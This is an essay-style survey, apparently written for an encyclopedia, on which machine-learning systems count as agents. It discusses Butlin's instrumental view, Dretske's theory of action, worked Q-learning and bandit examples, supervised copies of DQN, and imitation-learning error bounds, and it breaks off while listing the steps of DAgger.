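# Which machine-learning systems count as agents

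## Learning programs and the question of what makes an agent

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that deals with programs that get better at a task by adjusting themselves to data, whereas in an older style of programming a person wrote out the rules. Computer scientists call some of these programs agents and others models, filters, classifiers or tools. An agent is a system that acts toward goals, but philosophers and engineers disagree about what a system must do, or what history it must have, to count as one.

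A spam filter takes in an email and outputs the probability that it is junk. A Go program takes in a board position and outputs a move. A self-driving car turns camera images and other sensor readings into steering, acceleration and braking. A trading system takes in market prices and sends orders to buy and sell. All four programs learn, but which of them act, and which only compute? It seems natural to say that the car acts and the filter only computes, and the philosopher Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, lists spam filters among systems that "do not seem to be agents".

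The contrast is intuitive but hard to justify. All four programs do arithmetic inside the computer. A Go move is only a number that identifies a point on the board, and a mail service that hides an email in the junk folder changes something in the world. If there is a real difference, it might lie in how the program learned, what people have connected it to, or how an observer chooses to describe it.

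### Three kinds of learning

In supervised learning, the data are examples labelled with the correct answers. To train a spam filter, engineers collect many emails that people have already marked as junk or not junk. The training program feeds one email to the filter, compares the filter's probability with the label, and slightly adjusts the filter's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next email. Aslanides (2016), in the master's thesis *AIXIJS*, formalises the aim as choosing the parameters that minimise the expected value of L(x, y, y′), where x is the input, y is the correct label, y′ is the program's prediction, and L is the loss, which penalises error. In the standard set-up, each example is drawn independently from the same source, and the filter's output does not affect which email comes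 next.

Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without labels, such as the same pile of emails with the marks removed. A clustering program might describe each email by its word counts and sort the pile into five groups. It places five centre points among the emails, assigns each email to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. Nobody tells the program that one of the groups is junk, and its only feedback is a measure of closeness that the user chose in advance. Self-supervised learning is a variant in which the data supply the correct answers. For example, the training program hides the next word of a text, a language model predicts it, and the hidden word serves as the correct answer.

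Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a program. Dunjko and Briegel (2017), in *Machine learning & artificial intelligence in the quantum domain*, compare it to teaching a dog a trick by giving it a treat whenever it performs well. For a Go program, the data are the positions that come up in play, the feedback might be 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one, and the training program adjusts the rule for choosing moves to increase the total reward. A reward carries less information than a label because it does not show which move would have been right. It may also arrive a hundred moves late, so the training method has to work out which of those moves contributed to the result. The positions also depend on the program's own earlier moves, whereas the spam filter's training emails were fixed before it produced any output.

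The boundaries between the three are not sharp. In online learning, a program classifies one item at a time and then receives the correct answer. Dunjko and Briegel point out that one can count each correct classification as a reward, which makes this a restricted case of reinforcement learning. A single product may also have learned in more than one way. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, combined reinforcement learning with standard methods of learning from data. Researchers in reinforcement learning nonetheless routinely call their learners "agents" and seldom use the word for a classifier. Butlin defends this habit on the ground that only reinforcement learning favours outputs for what they make possible later.

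### Policies, episodes and loops

A system's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it outputs. A policy can be very simple. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence (Russell and Norvig, 2010), describes a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares whose policy is to suck if its square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. One could write any policy as a table with a row for every possible history of observations, but a table for chess would need more rows than the observable universe has atoms. Engineers often use a neural network instead, a large adjustable formula that computes the output on demand.

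The environment is whatever lies outside the system, supplies its inputs and may change in response to its outputs. What counts as outside depends on how one defines the system. If the system is the network that steers a car, the car's tyres and brakes are part of the environment, along with the road.

When a system's outputs affect its later inputs, the two form a closed loop. For example, when a self-driving car turns its wheels, its cameras soon show a different stretch of road. An episode is one connected run of inputs and outputs, such as a game, a drive or a trading day. Russell and Norvig explain that each game in a chess tournament is an episode because the moves in one game generally don't affect how well the player does in the next. For a machine that spots defective parts on an assembly line, each episode is a single input and a single output, because its decision about one part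 doesn't affect whether the next is defective. Russell and Norvig call chess and taxi driving sequential because an early choice can have consequences much later.

The same job can fall on either side, depending on how the program is used. Russell and Norvig give the example of medical diagnosis. If a hospital uses the program only to name a disease from a list of symptoms, each case is a single step. If the program may also propose tests and follow the treatment, its earlier outputs affect what it observes later.

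A program's parameters change during training, and people use the result during deployment. Engineers usually stop the learning before they deploy a program, which leaves a frozen policy. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise this as an unexamined habit of their field. In their account, researchers let a program play an enormous number of games of backgammon or Go until it plays well enough, then regard the learning as finished. They would prefer to study systems that keep adapting. If learning is what makes a system an agent, it is unclear whether a frozen policy still is one.

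### From the textbook definition to the payroll program

Russell and Norvig define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on it through actuators. A robot has cameras for sensors and motors for actuators. For software, keystrokes and network packets count as sensory input, and writing a file or displaying something on a screen counts as action.

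Almost anything qualifies under this definition. A thermostat has a thermometer and a switch, and Wiggins's university lecture *Intelligent Agents*, which uses nearly the same definition, lists thermostats as examples along with robots and people. Another textbook chapter, *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, starts from the definition "something that acts in an environment" and includes a worm, a lamp, a corporation and a program that buys and sells. Russell and Norvig write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator". They intend the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from a later edition of the textbook that lists the lamp, similarly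 treats whether an agent has purposes as a modelling assumption, which would make agency depend at least partly on who is describing the system.

That position is coherent, but it doesn't explain how the car differs from the spam filter. The problem arises, as Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, because every program is an agent if its input counts as sensing, its output counts as acting, and whatever supplies the input and receives the output counts as its environment. Dunjko and Briegel accept this result, writing that in computer science "all non-trivial computer programs are also agents".

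Franklin and Graesser wanted to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. They reviewed ten definitions then in circulation and tried several of them on a payroll program. IBM's definition required "some degree of independence", and they wondered whether a payroll program would qualify if it started itself on a certain day of the month. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts "so as to effect [sic] what it senses in the future".

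The payroll program fails two of the conditions for being an agent. Loosely speaking, it senses and acts, since it reads the hours worked and issues the payments, but "its output would not normally effect what it senses later". It also lacks continuity, because it runs once and then lies dormant until someone calls it again. Franklin and Graesser think that most ordinary programs fail one or both of these conditions. The remaining condition, having an agenda, excludes much less than it seems to, because they allow goals that a designer built in, so the payroll program might meet it with the agenda of paying the staff.

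Under their definition, whether a system is an agent depends on its setting. A robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in an environment without light. A spell checker that runs when the user calls it is typically not an agent, but one that watched the typing and corrected on the fly "might well be", although the task is the same. The definition doesn't require learning, which their table lists as an optional property along with mobility and personality, so a chess program with hand-written rules is as good a candidate as one that taught itself.

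The definition gives roughly the expected answers for the four programs. The Go program's move changes the board it receives next, and the car's steering changes its view. The trading system's order changes its holdings, which a sensible trading program checks before placing another order. The spam filter's decision on one email normally doesn't affect the next email. But spammers will reword messages that get blocked, so the filter's decisions can change what it receives later. Likewise, a payroll program's error may come back to it the next month as a correction. Franklin and Graesser anticipated such cases, conceding that a precise definition of a real-world concept "must fail around the edges".

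### What "the system" refers to

Much confusion comes from the word "system", which can refer to the trained model, the training process that produced it, or the whole product people build around it.

| Program | Trained model | Training process | Whole product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Formula that scores an email | Correction of the scores against people's marks | Mail service that moves junk and collects users' complaints |
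| Go program | Network that rates moves and positions | Practice games and the updates that follow them | Program that searches ahead, chooses and plays |
| Self-driving car | Network that turns sensor readings into a path | Fitting the network to recorded or simulated driving | Vehicle with cameras, brakes, maps and safety rules |
| Trading system | Model that forecasts a price | Refitting the forecast to new market data | Software that sizes orders, sends them and enforces loss limits |

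A learned model and the system that uses it can deserve different verdicts. In automated trading, for example, a model may only forecast tomorrow's price, while the software around it buys the shares. Russell and Norvig write that agent = architecture + program, where the architecture is the computing device with its physical sensors and actuators. On that account, a network stored in a file and connected to nothing is at most one of the two parts of an agent. Benthall and Clark (2025) draw a similar line for current commercial products in *Validity Is What You Need*. They separate the foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, from the application that a company builds on it, and hold that what the industry sells as "agentic AI" is mainly the application.

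The training process should be considered separately from the trained model because it responds to success and failure even when the model does not. A Go program in training changes after a run of lost games, but once its parameters are frozen, further losses don't change it. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, objects to the field's custom of calling the trained network an agent because this assumes that it is one. The essay recommends "policy", which leaves open whether the network has goals. This is good advice for anyone studying which kinds of training produce agents, because calling every trained network an agent answers that question in advance.

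### Minimal agency and the thermostat

The agency in question is minimal agency, which Butlin describes as the most basic distinction between agents and other things. He argues that making plans, collaborating, having emotions and reflecting on one's own motives matter to being human but don't seem essential to acting.

Agency and responsibility are separate issues. After a car crash, a court can make the manufacturer pay without deciding whether the car was pursuing a goal, and a fox pursues a rabbit without being answerable to anyone. Minimal agency does not require consciousness either. Franklin and Graesser count a bacterium as an agent, and one can agree with them while doubting that a bacterium feels anything. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else. Franklin and Graesser note that whoever acts in another's place is also acting, so the legal sense presupposes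 the basic one. The commercial sense is narrower. Benthall and Clark define "agentic AI" as a way of delivering software to businesses, and they note that a robot exploring the deep sea on its own would not qualify.

The thermostat is a useful control case because we fully understand how it works. It measures a room's temperature, turns the heating on when the reading drops below a set point, and turns it off when the room is warm again. It runs continuously in a closed loop, since the heating changes its next reading, but it does not learn. Franklin and Graesser admit that it satisfies every clause of their definition and accept it as an agent, remarking that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. Butlin finds it unappealing to call a thermostat an agent, which gives him one reason (by his own account not a satisfying one) to require that an agent has learned its behaviour. Russell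 and Norvig make a related point when they write that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on its own percepts, since a thermostat relies on its designer for everything.

If a thermostat is an agent, then agency requires very little, and the Go program, the car and the trading system are agents too. Anyone who denies that a thermostat is an agent has to say what it lacks. If the first impression was right and the spam filter is not an agent, then learning alone is not enough to make a system one, because the filter did learn.

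## Why reinforcement learners are said to be agents and supervised learners not

Reinforcement learners are so routinely called agents that the word appears in definitions of reinforcement learning. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, defines it as the way a living or artificial agent learns how to behave from signals of how good or bad things are. Sripada's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describe reinforcement-learning algorithms as the basis for agency in artificial systems. A spam filter also learns, and neither statement explains what a reinforcement learner has that the filter lacks. Butlin tries to justify the custom, starting from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that the right kind of learning turns mere behaviour into action.

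### Dretske's three conditions

Dretske developed the theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and in several articles. An action, in his view, is behaviour that thought governs. As Butlin sets it out, an output of type B is an action if it meets three conditions:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
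3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

One example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view, which meets the first condition. While exploring, the bird pecks at various things, finds the red pellets palatable, and comes to eat them selectively. The visual state now triggers pecking, which meets the second condition.

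The third condition is about why this link formed. If the visual state had occurred at random, pecking in that state would have brought no more food than pecking at any other time, and the bird would not have learned to do it. The state's correlation with red pellets is therefore part of why it now causes pecking. For Dretske, this makes the state a representation of red pellets, and he is willing to say that the bird thinks or believes there are red pellets in front of it. The belief causes the pecking because of what it is about, which is what he means by behaviour governed by thought.

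Dretske uses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, as a contrast. Some state inside the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change, but the plant never learned to respond this way, so it fails the second condition, as a thermostat does.

### AlexNet and the instrumental view

Butlin objects that the theory counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that helped launch the current era of deep learning, sorts images into 1,000 categories by giving each category a probability. It learned to do this from labelled pictures, much as a spam filter learns from marked emails, through small adjustments to its parameters, or weights.

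AlexNet nonetheless meets all three conditions. After some training, a particular pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and the network gives "panda" a high probability when that pattern occurs. It learned to do this because of the correlation, since training tends to preserve weights that lead from the pattern to the right label. On Dretske's theory, AlexNet therefore acts when it labels a picture. Butlin finds this implausible because AlexNet "does not pursue any goal". It performs a function, but that does not make it an agent, since a heart also performs a function and is not an agent.

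Dretske might have rejected the example. He wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because *Explaining Behavior* discusses learning in artificial networks, and it is hard to see how AlexNet's training could fail to be learning. Training changes the system in response to feedback, and the changes improve performance because engineers designed the system to change in this way. A defender of Dretske could also accept that AlexNet acts. Someone who already counts thermostats as agents will not mind counting an image classifier too, so the objection needs more support than the feeling that AlexNet is the wrong sort of thing to be an agent.

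Butlin explains the difference by comparing the feedback that each kind of learner receives. In supervised learning, a label concerns only the input the learner has just received, whereas a reinforcement learner's feedback includes the next state of the environment as well as the reward. A reinforcement learner's success is also measured over a whole episode, so it may do well by choosing an output that brings no reward now but leads to better rewards later. Butlin calls an output instrumental if the system produces it because it contributes to good performance over an episode.

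His repair of Dretske's theory, the instrumental view, has two conditions. The first, a shorter version of Dretske's requirement, is that the entity at least sometimes responds to different inputs with different outputs, partly because of learning. The second is that this process is sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about "input-output-input contingencies" (what tends to follow which output in which situation) must influence the process, and that the process must have the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over episodes.

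AlexNet meets the first condition but not the second. Its training program uses the image, the network's answer and the correct label, none of which concerns the next image. Even if AlexNet's answers determined which image came next, the training program would not take that effect into account.

Learning and instrumental behaviour can occur separately. A robot that engineers have programmed to run efficiently through one specific maze behaves instrumentally, since each turn serves to reach the exit, but it has not learned anything. AlexNet has learned but does not behave instrumentally. Butlin warns that having both is not enough for agency, because the learning itself has to respond to instrumental value. Otherwise a supervised copy of a reinforcement learner would count as an agent, since it has learned its outputs and they have instrumental value.

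*Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, proposes a similar idea, that a system is agent-like because it takes intermediate steps that it does not value in themselves. The essay treats this as a matter of degree, whereas Butlin's conditions are meant to divide agents from everything else.

### How Q-learning passes credit backwards

A program trained by Q-learning can come to favour an output that has never brought it a reward. Q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s, which depends partly on what the program does afterwards. With the true Q-values, the program could play optimally by always picking the action with the highest one. But it isn't given those values, and after each action it observes only the immediate reward and the new state.

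It therefore keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action, and corrects the estimate after each step by looking at the error:

R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

R is the reward just received. Q(s′,a′) is the current estimate for the best action in the new state s′. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The first two terms together are a new estimate of what action a was worth, and the last term is the old estimate. The program moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one, and the learning rate determines how far.

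Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and all the estimates start at 0. In state s1 the program can choose a3, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or a2, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to s2. In s2, action a4 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

On the first pass through a2 and a4, the error for a2 is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate does not change. The error for a4 is 10 − 0 = 10, because no further state follows, and adding half of this raises Q(s2,a4) to 5. On the second pass, a2 again brings no reward, but it now leads to a state with an estimated value of 5, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and Q(s1,a2) rises to 2.25. One trial of a3 gives it an estimate of only 0.5, so the program now ranks a2 higher, although a3 has brought a larger reward every time.

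| Completed passes through a2 and a4 | Q(s1,a2) | Q(s2,a4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many | close to 9 | close to 10 |

The estimate for a3 can never rise above 1, however often the program tries it.

The result depends on how the program explores and on its discount factor, γ. A program that always took the action with the highest estimate might try a3 first, get 1, and never reach s2, so the usual remedy is to make it pick an action at random every so often. In the long run a2 is worth 10γ, so a program with γ below 0.1 would end up choosing a3. With γ at 0, the estimate for a2 would stay at 0, because the program's estimates would leave out instrumental value. Such a program would still be called a reinforcement learner, so the label does not guarantee that a learner passes Butlin's test.

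Butlin's main example of an agent is DQN, which reached human-level performance on Atari video games by combining Q-learning with a deep neural network. Its inputs are the pixels on the screen, its outputs are the joystick moves and button presses available to a human player, and its reward is the change in the score. The network replaces Q-learning's table of estimates because there are too many possible screens to list.

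DQN's training resembles AlexNet's in that both networks learn from shuffled examples, each with a target that the output should approach. AlexNet's examples are pictures, while DQN's come from its own play. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an early version of DQN, which stores its recent experience in a memory and trains on random samples from it. The sampling is random because consecutive moments of a game are so alike that learning from them in order is inefficient.

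AlexNet and DQN differ in what each training example contains. An AlexNet example is a picture and its label. A DQN example is a screen, a move, the reward and the next screen, and the target for the move includes the network's own estimate of the next screen's value. Shuffling the examples destroys their order, but each DQN example still connects a move to its consequence, and so contains the information about what follows what that Butlin's second condition requires.

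### Lookahead, whole games and given models

Q-learning is model-free, meaning that the program never learns to predict which state an action will lead to. A model-based program learns this and uses the resulting model of its environment to choose actions. Butlin counts both kinds of program as agents. His model-based example, R-Max, keeps one table of the state to expect after each action and another of the expected reward. To choose an action, it calculates the total reward of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps ahead, then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. In the two-step example, it would find that a2 followed by a4 yields 10, while a3 yields 1. If it looked only one step ahead, it would choose a3, because the immediate reward is 1 for a3 and 0 for a2. Butlin's classification of R-Max as an agent therefore depends on its looking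 at least two steps ahead.

Monte Carlo control is a model-free method that learns from whole episodes. The program runs a fixed policy for many episodes and averages the total reward that followed each action in each state. It then changes the policy to favour the actions with higher averages, and repeats the process. In the example, it would record 10 whenever it took a2 and then a4, and 1 whenever it took a3. It has no record that a2 leads to s2, and it doesn't pass credit back step by step. But a2 gets its high average only because of where it leads, which Butlin considers enough for agency.

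If meeting Butlin's two conditions is enough for agency, an agent need not be a sophisticated machine. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a learner for noughts and crosses out of matchboxes, one for each position in the game, with beads of a different colour for each possible move. To choose a move, he drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game he added beads to the boxes used in play or removed some, depending on the result. An opening move that leads to wins therefore gains beads even though it brings no immediate reward, so the boxes, together with a person who follows the rules for the beads, seem to satisfy both conditions. One can take this as a welcome consequence of a theory of minimal agency or as a sign that the theory still counts too many things as agents.

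Butlin counts R-Max as an agent but not planners, which receive a complete model of their environment from the programmer and compute the best policy from it. A planner may run exactly the same search as R-Max and choose exactly the same moves. His only reason for denying that it is an agent is that it has not learned anything and therefore has "little autonomy". This is awkward for anyone drawn to his theory by the importance it gives to doing one thing for the sake of another, because a planner does that as thoroughly as any system could.

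### Is pulling a lever an action?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses which of several slot-machine levers to pull. Each lever pays out at random at its own average rate, and the program has to find out which one pays best. Butlin holds that systems for solving such problems are generally not agents. Pulling a lever does not change the state of the environment, so a system gains nothing by exploiting the effects of its outputs on its later inputs.

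It sounds odd to say that a single rewarded choice is not an action. A doctor who chooses between two experimental drugs for a series of unrelated patients is in much the same position as the bandit program, and she certainly acts each time she prescribes one. The instrumental view can count her as acting because, on that view, what matters is the process that produced an output, not how many steps the task has. The doctor became able to choose drugs through a lifetime of learning that one thing leads to another, while a program that only keeps a running average for each lever has no such history.

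Dretske's bird is a harder case. If pecking at and eating a red pellet is a single output, the reward is immediate, and the bird learns nothing more complicated about pellets than a bandit program learns about levers. To count the eating as an action, Butlin would have to say that the bird's way of learning is sensitive to longer sequences, even though this lesson is not. That seems right for real birds, but it implies that the same pecking, learned from the same pellets, would not be an action in a simpler animal that could learn only from immediate rewards.

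Bandit problems can also involve planning ahead, because a pull can be worth making for what it reveals. Suppose that lever A pays 1 on 60 per cent of pulls, that lever B either always pays 1 or never pays, with equal chances, and that the program has two pulls left. Pulling A twice gives 1.2 on average. Pulling B first gives only 0.5 on average, but it shows which kind of lever B is. Half the time the program can then pull B again for a certain 1, and otherwise it can pull A for an average of 0.6, so the second pull is worth 0.8 on average and the total is 1.3. A program that reasons this way gives up some reward now to get more later, although its pulls change only what it knows about the levers and not the levers themselves.

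Butlin's verdict seems sound for programs that average payouts and occasionally pull a lever at random. It is much less convincing for a program that chooses a pull to gain information, since doing something for what it makes possible later was supposed to be the mark of an agent. His "generally" allows exceptions, and perhaps this kind of program should be one.

### From functions to goals

The instrumental view is meant to explain why an agent can succeed or fail. A glacier affects its surroundings but isn't supposed to do anything, whereas a heart is supposed to pump blood, and a weak heart does this badly. According to a mainstream theory in the philosophy of biology, the heart has this function because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce, and that is why hearts exist now.

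Something can persist because of an effect that is not its function. Butlin repeats a well-known example, a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who says that particular processes create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Both processes preserve some features of a population or system and alter others, depending on the environment's feedback on the effects of those features. Training AlexNet preserves the weights that lead from panda pictures to the "panda" label, so the function of those weights is to produce that label.

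AlexNet's parts therefore have functions, but a goal would have to belong to AlexNet as a whole. In Butlin's account, a system gets a goal when its learning uses information about what follows its outputs and changes the system in ways that make a particular kind of feedback, greater reward, more likely over episodes. We can then explain why the system produced a certain output, as well as why it has certain features. For example, the Q-learner took a2 because a2 tends to lead to a reward of 10. Reaching that reward is a standard for the whole system, because the whole system carries out the sequence of actions, and an action that leads away from the reward fails by that standard.

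A critic could reply that AlexNet as a whole also has something to aim at, correct labels, and that we can explain its answer "panda" by the success of such answers in training. Butlin has to explain why producing correct labels is only a function. I think the best answer he could give is that nothing in AlexNet's case requires us to consider anything beyond the image it is currently classifying.

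The label is right or wrong for that picture alone. The Q-learner's choice of a2 brings no immediate reward and makes sense only in light of what follows.

Butlin uses "goal" in a weaker sense than the one we apply to people. A system can have a goal in his sense without having an aim in mind, and so can an animal acting from habit, even though psychologists contrast habit with goal-directed behaviour.

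Engineers chose the game score as DQN's reward, but that doesn't show that DQN has no goals. An animal doesn't choose what tastes good to it either, and we don't conclude that it has no goals when it looks for food. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that the standard theory of reinforcement learning takes reward as given, without explaining where it comes from. Explaining an animal's rewards by the needs of its body, and those needs by evolution, only moves the question back, because evolution presupposes things that already persist and replicate. The paper looks for minimal agency in that self-persistence, which DQN lacks.

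### Why learning, and why history?

Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, raised the best-known objection to Dretske, asking why learning must connect the internal state with the behaviour when design or evolution could set up the same connection. Butlin accepts Dretske's claim for the sake of argument and admits that a full defence would take more than he offers.

Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that an agent must control what it does, so the mechanism that produces its behaviour must belong to it, and that a system comes to own its mechanism by learning. Räz illustrates this with a simple program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and at first the program has no information about what the arrows mean. As it learns which responses succeed, control passes from the designers to the program.

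This explains why design might not count, since a designer who fixes every response stays in control. It explains less well why evolution might not count, because evolution is not another controller that an animal's inherited behaviour could belong to. It also does not distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning, because AlexNet's designers did not decide how it would recognise a panda either.

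Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, defends the view that history can determine what something is for. She concedes that it is often vague what natural selection or learning has selected for, but argues that the vagueness is local and that most such purposes are fairly definite. If she is right, a system's history can give it goals. But she treats selection and learning alike, which makes Dennett's question more pressing. A spider that builds its web by instinct does a great deal of work before it catches anything, and selection favoured that work because it led to catching prey. Requiring an agent to do its own learning would exclude thermostats, but it would also exclude the spider, whose ancestors did the "learning", and that seems a serious drawback.

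The swampman case tests the reliance on history. By chance, a perfect replica of a living adult emerges from a swamp. It walks, talks and reaches for a glass of water as the original would, but it has never learned anything. Butlin accepts that the replica would not immediately be an agent, because it has no past learning to explain its behaviour. In his view, a reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one if its policy is later frozen.

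Whether this is acceptable depends on what the concept is for. The replica's history doesn't help predict what it will do next, because it will do whatever the original would have done. But history matters when explaining why the replica reaches for the glass, since nothing in its past led it to reach because of the effects of reaching. Ordinary software copies don't raise this problem. When engineers copy a trained network to another computer, the copy's parameters come from the original's training, so the copy shares the history that explains them.

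Butlin considers judging a system by the reasoning it does at the moment of choice, which would avoid the problem. He objects that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning at that moment, so this test would make it hard to tell them apart. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a different criterion that also depends on what the system is like now. It holds that the essential property of an agent is its ability to model what would happen if it acted in various ways. The replica would qualify at once, and so would R-Max. It is doubtful that DQN would, because it estimates how much reward each available move would bring, including the moves it does not make, but does not predict the situation that would result.

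Butlin's wording has since changed. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of university slides on his later work, defines an agent as an entity *capable* of producing outputs that its sensitivity to instrumental value may explain. The slides add that the system must modify itself systematically, so a single lucky change is not enough. A replica with a working brain could do that from its first minute, so it may qualify as an agent more easily under the later wording than under the earlier one.

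### Acting for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (*Mind & Language*, 2023), Butlin assumes that agency comes in several forms. He thinks that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for the minimal form, and that those that use a model of their environment to search forward can do something more, which "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

Suppose that a Q-learner and a program with a model have both learned the two-step example thoroughly, and that a4 then stops giving a reward. The program with a model needs to correct only one entry, the reward for a4. The next time it looks ahead from s1, it finds 0 at the end of that path and takes a3. The Q-learner still has a value of 9 for a2. With the same learning rate and discount factor, it has to go through a2 and a4 six times without reward before that value drops below 1. Its preference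 for a2 had a good basis in the past, but it no longer has access to that basis. The program with a model chooses a2 because it currently represents a4 as rewarding, and it stops choosing a2 when that representation changes.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, applies the same idea to people. It defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment, and uses this definition to argue against the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people first settle on an intention and then work out the means. If planning is simulation, the abstract argues, people select means and ends together. Its evidence comes from experiments in which a first choice affects which options appear later, and people's first choices reflect both the chances of reaching those options and their rewards. A Q-learner's first choices would also come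 to reflect these, given enough trials, so the evidence that would favour a model is how quickly people change their first choice when something later in the task changes.

On this view, model-free systems such as DQN are agents but perhaps do not act for reasons. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) compares them to people using fast, automatic thinking, which psychologists call System 1. It argues that neither psychology nor criminal law rules out intent without deliberation, provided that one considers the whole policy and the environment in which the system learned it. Like Butlin, the paper relies on the system's past learning to account for what the system does not work out when it chooses.

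## Supervised learners whose outputs change their later inputs

Butlin's instrumental view, which ties agency to how a system learned, is hardest to accept when it implies that only one of two systems that behave alike is an agent.

### The supervised copy

Once DQN has learned an Atari game, it amounts to a rule that gives a move for every screen. An engineer can record each screen and DQN's move as it plays, then train a second network on these pairs, just as AlexNet was trained on labelled pictures. If the training succeeds completely, the second network plays exactly as DQN does, passing up points now and scoring more later, although it has never received a reward.

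People sometimes cite such copies to argue that agency doesn't require reinforcement learning. Butlin replies that the copy is not an agent, because agency depends on a system's history and not only on its current dispositions. He grants that the copy's moves have instrumental value in a sense, since that value is why DQN made the same moves. But the copy was trained only to match DQN's moves, one screen at a time, and the same training would have copied a bad player equally well. Talk of instrumental value is then merely "an interpretative gloss on the meaning of the target function", which in this case is DQN's policy.

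The counter-argument is that two systems with the same dispositions should get the same verdict, since predicting either network, or stopping it from scoring, would take the same steps. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) fits this argument because it describes goal-directedness as the degree to which a system "acts as if it is designed/trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective". The copy would rate as high as DQN on that measure.

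The instrumental view also has a problem with copies. On this view, a file copy of DQN's parameters shares DQN's history and therefore its agency, but a copy that learned from examples of DQN's play shares neither. Yet both copies play well because DQN once learned from rewards. A defender of the view can answer that the file copy has the parameters that the rewards shaped, while the supervised copy may have quite different ones. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why how the information was passed on should determine whether a machine acts.

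A network's training history matters more if it keeps learning. If the game's scoring changes, DQN can adapt to the new rewards, while the copy needs a new teacher. Freezing both networks removes this difference. But in practice two such networks seldom behave exactly alike, because a copy trained on examples tends to fail in situations the examples left out.

### Imitation and compounding error

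Engineers use imitation learning to train systems to copy an expert, usually a person, as when a car learns from human drivers. A program records each situation the expert faces and what the expert does in it. Supervised learning then fits a policy to these pairs. Once the policy takes over the task, its own actions affect what it observes next.

The trouble starts at this last step. A driver who always keeps to the middle of the road provides no examples of what to do at the edge. If the policy steers slightly wrong, the car drifts to where the view is unfamiliar, so the next error is more likely, and the car drifts further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on the damage grows with the square of the episode's length:

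J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of an episode of T steps, where each step costs at most 1. The expert's policy is π*, the learned policy is π, and ε is the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert in the situations the expert encounters. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, then T²ε is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

The square arises because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can cause errors in up to T steps. For example, if one mistake made every later action wrong, a policy with this error rate would average about 4.9 wrong actions in 100 steps. A policy whose error rate looks negligible on the recorded data can therefore drive poorly.

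Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state a better bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations that the learned policy gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. If one mistake can ruin the whole episode, u may be as large as T, which would make this bound no better than the earlier one.

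To get a low error rate in those situations, they proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the record.
2. This policy performs the task, and the program records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The program adds the new examples to the old ones, trains the next policy on all of them, and returns to step 2.

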